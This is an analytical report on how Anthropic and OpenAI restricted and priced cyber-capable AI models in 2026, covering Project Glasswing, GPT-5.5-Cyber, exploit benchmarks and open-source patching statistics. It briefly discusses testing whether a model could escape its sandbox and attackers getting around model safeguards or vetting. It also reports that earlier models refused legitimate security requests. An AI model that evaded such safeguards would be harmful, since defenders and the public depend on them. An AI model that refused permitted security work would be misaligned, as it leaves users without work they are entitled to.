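OpenAI also chooses its users more than its language about democratic access implies. It promised clear, objective criteria and wanted to automate the checks over time. But according to its help page for applicants, approval is not automatic, and the company considers, among other things, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A firm that protects thousands of customers will presumably do better on that test than a small hospital that wants to protect itself. Choosing users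 this way may well be sensible when the tool is dangerous.

Anthropic trusted its users more when it came to monitoring. Its classifiers sorted suspicious activity into three categories: prohibited uses, such as building a computer worm; high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic had vetted every partner, so it monitored all three without blocking them. For strong models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in most cases, high-risk dual uses, so the public could search for flaws but seldom turn them into attacks.

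OpenAI kept some blocks in place even at its highest level. It also warned that customers who wanted "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts, might face limits on the permissive models. *Asymmetry by Design* had noted that security customers dislike being watched. OpenAI reserved the right to go against that preference, but did not say how often it would.

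### The argument over "winners and losers"

OpenAI presented its April expansion as reflecting a different philosophy from Anthropic's. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI similarly wrote in its announcement that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not name Anthropic but was almost certainly referring to it.

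Matin's objection has some force. Organisations that were not invited also have flaws in their systems, and a developer in San Francisco cannot easily tell which regional water company most needs help. The disadvantage of being excluded also lasts after access opens, because firms with early access learn how to use the model while others wait.

In the same announcement, however, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Willison pointed out that day that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in an extra application form, which did not seem to him very different from Glasswing. US government agencies could not yet get the model, although OpenAI was discussing it with them.

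Two weeks later OpenAI restricted access further while repeating its objection to restriction. On 29 April it published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan for "democratizing" AI-powered defence. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders" within days. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, a news outlet that covers government technology, OpenAI criticised those who would limit advanced capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners" (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026).

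Altman's post was milder than either Matin's remark or the company's statement. He said that OpenAI would work with the whole ecosystem and the government to "figure out trusted access for cyber" (reproduced in Dataconomy, 2026). OpenAI seems not to have settled on an approach by then.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy. It had written on 14 April that models trained to be more permissive would need "more restrictive deployments", so the limits on GPT-5.5-Cyber followed its stated policy. Any customer could also use GPT-5.5 itself, so a small company without special access could still review its code with OpenAI's best general model, whereas one outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all. But this defence doesn't justify Matin's slogan, because both firms were choosing who could do the work that ordinary safeguards block.

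The two companies disagreed about safeguards. OpenAI believed its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release and expected similar ones to be enough for its next, more powerful models. Anthropic did not think it had adequate safeguards for Mythos Preview. Both could have been right about their own products. Neither named a level of performance at which it would change its mind, so outsiders had no way to hold either company to its position.

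Anthropic and OpenAI were also moving towards the same design. In a footnote to its April announcement, Anthropic promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work the safeguards on its upcoming Opus model would disrupt. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that the programme was running. It eased the blocks on a general model for vetted users, much as OpenAI had done in February.

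By the end of April OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to federal agencies, two weeks after withholding the model's predecessor from them. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. A judge had suspended the label, but the dispute gave OpenAI a clear opportunity with an important customer.

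### Was Mythos Preview as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Willison (2026) made this point in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but still thought the caution was justified. He had checked one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for good security. He found the patch, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records, and the code around it was about 27 years old.

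AI was already finding some old flaws by then. Willison quoted the maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who had noticed that AI-written flaw reports had gone from rubbish to mostly real. If the restriction was justified, it was probably because of the risk of AI exploiting flaws rather than just finding them.

Anthropic's best-known evidence on exploits comes from the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These successes don't represent 181 different ways into a browser, because almost every successful run in the formal version of the test relied on the same two flaws, both of which Mozilla had since patched. Anthropic had also removed some of the browser's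 other defences. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic took those two flaws out of the test.

Academic tests gave similar results. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of them, while no other model did so on any with the standard set-up. On ExploitGym, a university-led set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded as intended on 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench researchers then verified those results. The research group Epoch AI compared about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

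Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could break into a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But the network was small and weakly secured, and it had no active defenders. The model failed against a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The testers regarded these results as a minimum because the model's performance was still improving when it reached its usage limit.

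So the danger was real enough to justify caution, but Anthropic's estimate of how long defenders had was much less reliable. Axios reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. GPT-5.5 came out little more than two weeks later. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to rank the two models, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

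This did not end the head start immediately, because attackers still had to get around the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 or obtain vetted access under false pretences. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for a later version of the programme, that identity checks will not prevent all misuse. But Anthropic's restriction now protected the public only as far as OpenAI's safeguards held. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months.

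### By-product or product

As Mosk noted, Mythos Preview's hacking skills were a by-product of better coding and reasoning. This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the training, but OpenAI's experience supports it. OpenAI also linked its models' growing cyber skills to steady improvement in coding, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, nearly matched Mythos Preview in the UK tests. Demand for coding, rather than for defence, therefore probably drove these skills.

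Because Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product, Anthropic could not withhold it and sell the rest of the model until it had safeguards that separated the two. In terms of the earlier payoff formula, withholding the whole model gave up profit from programmers, lawyers, scientists and other customers who would have paid for a better model. Around 50 security users were unlikely to make up for that, especially while they were spending credits. Demand from defenders therefore does little to explain why Anthropic withheld the model, although it helps explain why the company let anyone outside use it. Scarce computing power might also have contributed to the restriction, since a small programme needs less of it and models of this kind are costly to run.

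GPT-5.4-Cyber, by contrast, was built in response to customer demand. OpenAI trained it for security customers, and Axios traced its design to partners' complaints that earlier models had refused legitimate requests. Project Glasswing may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but OpenAI had already mentioned an invitation-only level with more capable or permissive models in February, two months before Glasswing was known outside a small circle.

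It is harder to judge how much of what OpenAI built was new capability, because users see the same result whether a model cannot reverse-engineer a program or refuses to. OpenAI claimed additional capabilities for GPT-5.4-Cyber. It said the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was "primarily trained to be more permissive", and it did not expect that model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The evidence that security demand changed which requests the models refused is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it shaped their capabilities, which consists only of OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

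More permissive behaviour still matters, because an attacker who obtains such a model can use skills that safeguards would otherwise block. Restricting the model also loses the developer very little revenue. OpenAI, for example, could limit GPT-5.5-Cyber to a few defenders of critical infrastructure while still selling its general model to everyone else. In the same announcement, it said that it expected to offer defenders "even more cyber-capable models".

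## Customers, prices and pressure for wider access, April to June 2026

Security customers can influence a release decision by paying for a model or by making it awkward for the developer to keep refusing them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's early partners were paying very little for Claude Mythos Preview, while many of the organisations Anthropic had excluded wanted access.

### What early access cost

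Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and expected the credits to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read (input) and $125 per million tokens it wrote (output). A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one.

Suppose a company wants to search a program of a million lines. At ten tokens a line, reading it once takes 10 million input tokens and costs $250. Writing a million tokens of notes, tests and reports adds $125, for a total of $375. A serious search costs far more because the model repeatedly rereads the same files to test new ideas. If it uses a hundred times as many tokens, the search costs $37,500.

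Searching one program for $37,500 would be a small expense for a large bank, but searching a thousand would cost $37.5 million, a significant one. A volunteer maintainer could not afford even one search. The full $100 million would pay for about 2,700 searches, or roughly 50 for each original participant.

The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put the company's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%, so each dollar of sales cost about 56 cents to provide. If Mythos Preview had the same margin, the credits would cost at most $56 million. Its margin may well have been lower, though, because it was so expensive to run.

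Anthropic gave much less in cash than in credits. It donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used programs. Maintainers can use the credits to search for flaws, but not to pay people to check the reports.

OpenAI committed a tenth as much, $10 million in credits for its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. VPN Central's *OpenAI says Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits* describes a separate offer that gives open-source maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, API credits and, for some, access to OpenAI's code-scanning product.

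Free use is also a way to win customers. A bank that has rebuilt its security checks around one model will probably keep paying for it when the credits run out. AlgeriaTech, a news site, saw Mythos as a test of restricted products that sell for much more than ordinary access. Prices have since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model in the series starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview. At those prices, the $37,500 search would cost $12,000. Anthropic still limits the model to vetted organisations, so it either cannot charge much extra for exclusivity or has chosen not to.

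### Security products for ordinary customers

Both developers also sold security tools that did not require an invitation to a restricted programme. Anthropic's began in February as Claude Code Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. Hundreds of organisations tried it over the next two months, according to Techzine's *Anthropic Claude Security available to all Enterprise customers* (2026). On 30 April Anthropic renamed it Claude Security and opened it to all Enterprise customers, according to its *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* noted that the tool did not use Mythos.

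OpenAI had started earlier with Aardvark, an agent that a small group of customers tested in 2025, and released it as a preview on 6 March 2026 under the name Codex Security. According to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026), it analyses a customer's code, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment, writes an exploit to confirm each one is real, and proposes a fix. OpenAI made it available to business, education and ChatGPT Pro customers, with the first month free.

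So OpenAI was selling ordinary customers a product that wrote exploits while reserving its most permissive models for vetted customers. The two policies are compatible because a Codex Security customer gets a scan of a connected code repository, while a GPT-5.5-Cyber user can ask for almost anything. Offering exploit writing as part of a scanning product reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a criminal could still connect a copy of someone else's open-source project.

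Anthropic's Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, so a developer can apparently sell the results of such a model's work without giving customers unrestricted access to it. This is probably the clearest effect of security demand on how developers release a model.

Neither company appears to have published revenue for its security product. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Code, its programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. The lack of a similar figure for Claude Security suggests that its revenue was much smaller, although the product was also very new.

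### Could security sales alone change a release decision?

Anthropic's revenue run-rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). By 31 October it had reached about $81 billion, according to a filing with the US securities regulator cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The newest figure for OpenAI is about $50 billion at the end of November, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies may not count revenue in the same way, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), but the differences are small next to the gap between revenue and Anthropic's $100 million in credits. At May's rate, Anthropic earned that amount in about 19 hours.

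If Anthropic had 200 restricted partners and each spent $5 million a year on Mythos, they would bring in $1 billion, or 2.1% of the May run-rate. This estimate is generous, since only about 500 of Anthropic's customers were spending even $1 million a year in February. If a general release of the same model raised Anthropic's total sales by 3%, it would bring in $1.4 billion. A company that cared only about revenue would therefore not keep a model like Mythos restricted for the sake of its security partners.

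A mass market is worth more. In another invented example, 300,000 organisations each spend $10,000 a year on one developer's AI security tools. The developer would earn $3 billion a year, a little more than Claude Code was earning in February. A developer can reach that many customers only through a general release or a product such as Claude Security. This kind of demand therefore favours wider access, although $3 billion is under 4% of Anthropic's October run-rate.

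Anthropic also has much larger bills to pay. The filing that gives the $81 billion run-rate lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is more than it was earning in October. These obligations put it under heavy pressure to sell its best models widely, and security customers account for only a small part of that pressure.

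Mythos may have earned more by attracting attention than through direct sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) credits Mythos with part of Anthropic's revenue growth, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to an expected $10.9 billion in the second. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic's progress in coding and cybersecurity had attracted business customers. About 50 organisations using free credits cannot have added much to those sales. If Mythos helped, it was mostly by persuading other companies that Anthropic had the best technology, which led them to buy its generally available models. This is plausible, but neither article separates the effect from demand for coding, which is much better documented.

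### The organisations left out

Regulators helped make access seem necessary. Soon after the April announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called together the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that "banks of all sizes have expressed concern about access" to the model (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*).

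A small bank can benefit from the model without having access to it. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that large US banks with access passed some of their findings on to community and regional banks. These findings help a smaller bank if it uses the same payment software as the large bank, but they do not cover programs that only the smaller bank runs.

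Banks might also need Mythos for legal reasons. Thomas Vartanian, who runs a centre on financial technology and cybersecurity, told Kutler and Weldon that banks would have to determine whether the law required them to use Mythos or something similar to show that they had taken sufficient care. If courts came to expect this, a bank would want the model even if its own engineers thought it unnecessary, and a bank that could not get it could struggle to show that it had taken sufficient care.

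Critics abroad complained that Anthropic had chosen mostly American firms. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had still not arranged access. He argued that a purely national approach could not deal with cyber risk because banks in different countries are so closely connected. AlgeriaTech reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was getting access, but that agency advises governments and cannot search the private code of every European bank. *The Mythos Breakthrough*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, says that governments and companies around the world asked for the model, and that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicated requests from US agencies.

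Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Partners with Mythos were allowed to scan open-source code whether or not its maintainers had the model, so a maintainer without access might receive many reports from companies with far better tools and have to check them by hand. Access to the model would help with the checking, as would money or a second maintainer.

None of these groups had much commercial power over Anthropic, because most of its billions in revenue come from customers other than community banks and volunteer programmers. But they could complain to regulators and journalists that a private company had left them exposed, and central bankers were paying attention to such complaints.

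### Sharing findings, then adding partners

Anthropic first responded in May by changing Glasswing's rules, without giving anyone else the model. The change allowed partners to share their findings with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. Tolomia reports that partners previously had to keep findings inside the programme.

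The old rule helped keep details of unpatched flaws from leaking, but it also kept useful warnings from people running the same software. Changing it gave outsiders some of the benefit of Mythos without giving them its ability to write exploits. The change also weakened one advantage of being a partner, which a company trying to sell exclusivity would have wanted to preserve. However, published findings also advertise the model that found them.

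On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included industries largely missing from the first group: power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

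Anthropic did not name the organisations, although a few identified themselves, including Rubrik, a data-management company, and Broadridge, which supplies technology to financial firms. Anthropic said it had chosen organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours suppliers over their customers, so a maker of hospital software might qualify when a hospital would not. It is a sensible way to protect many people with few licences, but a small bank with unusual software of its own still had no way to get access.

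The expansion quadrupled the programme to two hundred participants. That was at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced cyber tools. The company planned further rounds of expansion, and it intended to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific tasks through its Cyber Verification Program.

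Outside demand very probably influenced who joined. Anthropic wrote that conversations with industry and governments had informed the expansion, and the new members addressed two of the most prominent criticisms, that the first group was too American and left out essential services. It is less convincing that demand caused the expansion itself. Anthropic had said in April that it intended the project to grow, and it may just have needed two months to vet new members and find the computing power.

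### Did demand also bring general release forward?

Anthropic wrote in the June announcement that it was working "as quickly as we can" to release Mythos-level capabilities generally, and that this would require highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, the public model with added safeguards.

That is an uncomfortably short time. Anthropic may have meant safeguards good enough for unrestricted cyber work, while Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model. The two statements would then be consistent, since the public got a Mythos-class model but only limited use of its hacking skill. The safeguards may also have been nearly ready on 2 June, and the announcement cautiously worded. Given the dates, the new partners' patching cannot have made the release safe, because most of them can barely have started.

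Fable 5 gave excluded defenders little help with the work they had complained about, because its safeguards were designed to block much of it. The model mainly benefited programmers, analysts and other customers who wanted a better general model. A larger restricted programme would have served small banks and water companies better, which suggests that Anthropic was not responding chiefly to them.

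Ordinary commercial pressure fits the timing at least as well. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since April. On 1 June, the day before the Glasswing expansion, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, shortly after raising $65 billion from investors. A company about to sell shares wants to show that it can turn its best model into revenue. But it also wants to avoid being blamed for a wave of cyberattacks, so the listing gave Anthropic a reason for caution too.

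Later revenue totals cannot show how much Anthropic or OpenAI earned from releasing any one model, because both companies were selling several new models at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in that quarter, but growth slowed and the company made an operating loss. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's rise of nearly 50% to demand for its newer models and business products.

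On this evidence, defensive demand widened restricted access fairly directly. Its effect on general release was probably small and mostly political. As more organisations complained about being shut out, it became harder to defend limiting a model to only 200 organisations.

### Marketing, incumbents and concentrated power

Some analysts had called the restricted launches a marketing exercise. Vartanian considered this possible, since hype accompanies any new technology product, but thought there were signs that Mythos was "much more than a brilliant marketing strategy". The outside tests described earlier support his view. The Glasswing name did have marketing value, even for other companies such as the security firm Synack, which began selling a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment".

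The better argument is that restricting access can benefit the companies that have it, whatever the motive. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with smaller security firms that had no access. Participants could also buy Mythos through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three more launch partners, which presumably earned something from the sales. Anthropic had good security reasons to choose firms with so many users, but these incumbents could benefit from the restriction without having asked for it.

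In *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support managed access, and they had proposed something very like Glasswing in 2025. But they argue that supporters should admit that it delays the benefits of new models, divides organisations into haves and have-nots, and makes a developer's claims hard to check because few outsiders can test the model. This last problem helps explain why the marketing charge was so difficult to refute in April.

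Ee and Kraprayoon, like Murphy and Stone, worry about organisations that cannot act on what a model finds. They want governments to choose priorities, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to install them, because security vendors have little reason to build tools for such a small and fragmented market. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. If they are right, neither more partners nor a general release would help the weakest organisations much.

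The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) is more critical of restriction. It argues that limits on access concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. As an example of misplaced priorities, it notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, seven times the value of Anthropic's credits. But it does not show that enthusiasm for restricting AI caused the proposed cut, and a government can limit access to a model while still funding its cybersecurity agency properly.

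The Stimson Center grants that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but objects to making it a habit. It does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith.

Anthropic replied that the restriction was a chance to prepare and could not last, because it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Its critics largely agree on the timing. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and Ee and Kraprayoon put the gap at about eight. To those worried about its power, Anthropic answered that an independent body might eventually be the best choice to run projects like Glasswing. It gave no date for handing over control, and until then it decides who gets access.

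### When private incentives point the wrong way

Even an honest developer may choose a policy that is not the best one for society. Commey warns of excessive restriction as well as the excessive release described earlier. A developer that restricts access keeps the profits from exclusivity but does not receive the full value of the defensive work that excluded users would have done.

The table uses invented numbers and the earlier payoff formula, in which the developer's payoff is its profit minus a share of the harm, here 30%. Society's score is the full value to users minus the full harm. Profit is not added separately because it is the part of that value users pay to the developer.

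| Case | Policy | Value to users | Harm | Developer's profit | Society's score | Developer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusivity pays | General release | 180 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 53 |
| Exclusivity pays | Restricted access | 100 | 20 | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| Wide sales pay | General release | 180 | 160 | 150 | 20 | 102 |
| Wide sales pay | Restricted access | 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 54 |

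The developer chooses the more profitable release policy, and in both cases society would be better off with the other one. The loss to society is small when exclusivity is more profitable and the developer restricts access, but large when wide sales are more profitable and the developer opts for general release.

Stricter liability corrects only the second mistake. It makes a developer pay for attacks that its model enables, but the developer still earns nothing for attacks that an excluded hospital could have prevented with access. If the developer had to bear all the harm, then in the case where wide sales are profitable it would score −10 for general release and 40 for restriction, and would rightly restrict. In the other case it would score −10 and 70, so it would prefer restriction even more strongly than before.

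Anthropic's finances in 2026 look more like the case where selling widely is profitable. Two hundred partners could not plausibly bring in as much as general customers, so a pure profit motive would have pushed the company to release Mythos Preview early. Holding it back for two months is therefore some evidence of caution, although a shortage of computing power could have had the same effect. Anthropic's legal form allows such a choice, though the law does not specify how much profit the company should give up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

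Over-restriction is more likely with specialised versions such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, because a developer loses little by keeping them scarce. Cheap substitutes limit how much it can charge for them, since a defender has little reason to pay extra for an exclusive model once a cheaper one is good enough for the task. Commey cites British government estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models. These are costs per run and do not account for differences in how well the models performed.

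A developer can also restrict access too much even when it earns nothing from exclusivity. The hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about would bring in little revenue and need a lot of help, so a developer loses almost nothing by excluding them. A subsidy for their use of the model would give it a reason to include them, as would a government contract that also paid for the engineers needed to help them.

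## What early access produced: flaws found, reported and fixed

The argument for giving selected defenders a model first is that they will fix flaws before attackers find them. By November 2026 Anthropic had published enough about Project Glasswing to test part of that argument, but its totals count different things. The model produces candidate flaws, some of which are mistakes. Someone has to confirm that a candidate is real and report it to the software's maintainers before patching, which is slow, can begin.

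### What partners found in their own software

On 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. It also withheld most details until patches were in wide use, so outsiders could not verify the number found.

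Cloudflare, a partner that carries and protects web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare runs its own service, so it can presumably install a fix as soon as it has written and tested one, but Anthropic did not say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

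Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time or become better at using the tools. The result is still the clearest success of early access. Mozilla employs people to repair the browser and can send the new version to most users through automatic updates.

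Other companies also shipped more patches. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many as usual into one release, and Microsoft said its monthly batches would keep growing for some time. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually publish a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, when a patch is ready, so the rise probably reflects repairs as well as discoveries. Other AI tools may account for some of the rise.

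In October Anthropic published much larger numbers. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total had so far been rated high or critical.

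The partners' May figure of 10,000 covers only serious flaws, while their October figure of 129,000 covers every severity, so the two are not directly comparable. Comparing 10,000 with 33,000 is closer to like for like, but still imprecise, because the later number includes open-source flaws and Anthropic had added about 150 organisations to the programme in June.

The partner figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic called them a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean about 650,000 flaws. That would require the partners who answered to have found no more than a fifth of the total. But partners with the most to report may also have been the most likely to answer, in which case scaling up their results would exaggerate the total. The 129,000 figure is safer to use, and it includes all the flaws those partners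 verified, whether or not they were patched.

### The open-source scan, step by step

Open-source flaws are easier to track because Anthropic reports them to outside maintainers and publishes a count for each step. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only this part of the project. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own product, the fix does not appear in Anthropic's records.

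By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by reproducing the problem and reassessing its severity. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes that the unchecked candidates would be confirmed at the same rate.

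By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported.

The table covers flaws of every severity. The May numbers come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November numbers come from the programme's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

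| Step | What it counts | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | Every separate crash or suspected flaw the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | Flaws that reviewers judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Reports sent to maintainers, reviewed or not | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | Machines running the fixed version | Unknown | Unknown |

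Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", which means that it had told the maintainers, not the public, as a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) noted in May. Not all of the reported flaws are among the confirmed ones. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

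Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Both shares look low partly because many of the reports were recent. A better test is to follow the reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May, for which the usual 90-day deadline had passed by 20 August. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 421 patches in total by late August. Some of these may have fixed flaws reported after 22 May, so maintainers had patched at most 26% of the May batch within about three months, and at most 39% by 2 November.

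Project Zero's 96.9% is far higher, but the comparison is harsh on the open-source maintainers, because Project Zero's researchers investigate each flaw and many of the companies they report to have paid security teams. Of Anthropic's 1,596 reports in May, 1,129 had not gone through the outside check, so some of them needed no patch.

Maintainers also seem to have fixed the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported and 2% of the rest. The danger has therefore probably fallen by more than the overall share patched suggests.

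Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that already have a patch, and 86% of the serious ones did not, so it is likely to rise as the more difficult repairs are finished.

The results of other developers' programmes are harder to trace to a patch. The Hacker News (2026) likens OpenAI's Daybreak, which gives defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work, to Anthropic's scheme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI said its Codex Security tool had scanned 1.2 million commits, or saved changes to code, but that figure measures only how much the tool read. The database flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found is a good example of what such an agent can do, but it is only one flaw.

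### How good were the reports?

Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% for the 6,376 candidates that the outside firms had reviewed by November, about 17% of the total. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. A high rate therefore does not necessarily mean that maintainers received many new bugs to fix.

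Some maintainers also received more than one report of the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reports sent, fell between the October and November updates because the company found that many reported findings duplicated others of its own. It marked the duplicates and stopped counting them. Most probably came from the unreviewed reports. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of those by October, and the November count is about 1,700 lower.

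The strongest public criticism came from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared 217 fixed flaws with 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 are candidates that no maintainer has seen. It would be just as misleading for Anthropic to present 37,966 as the number of flaws it had found.

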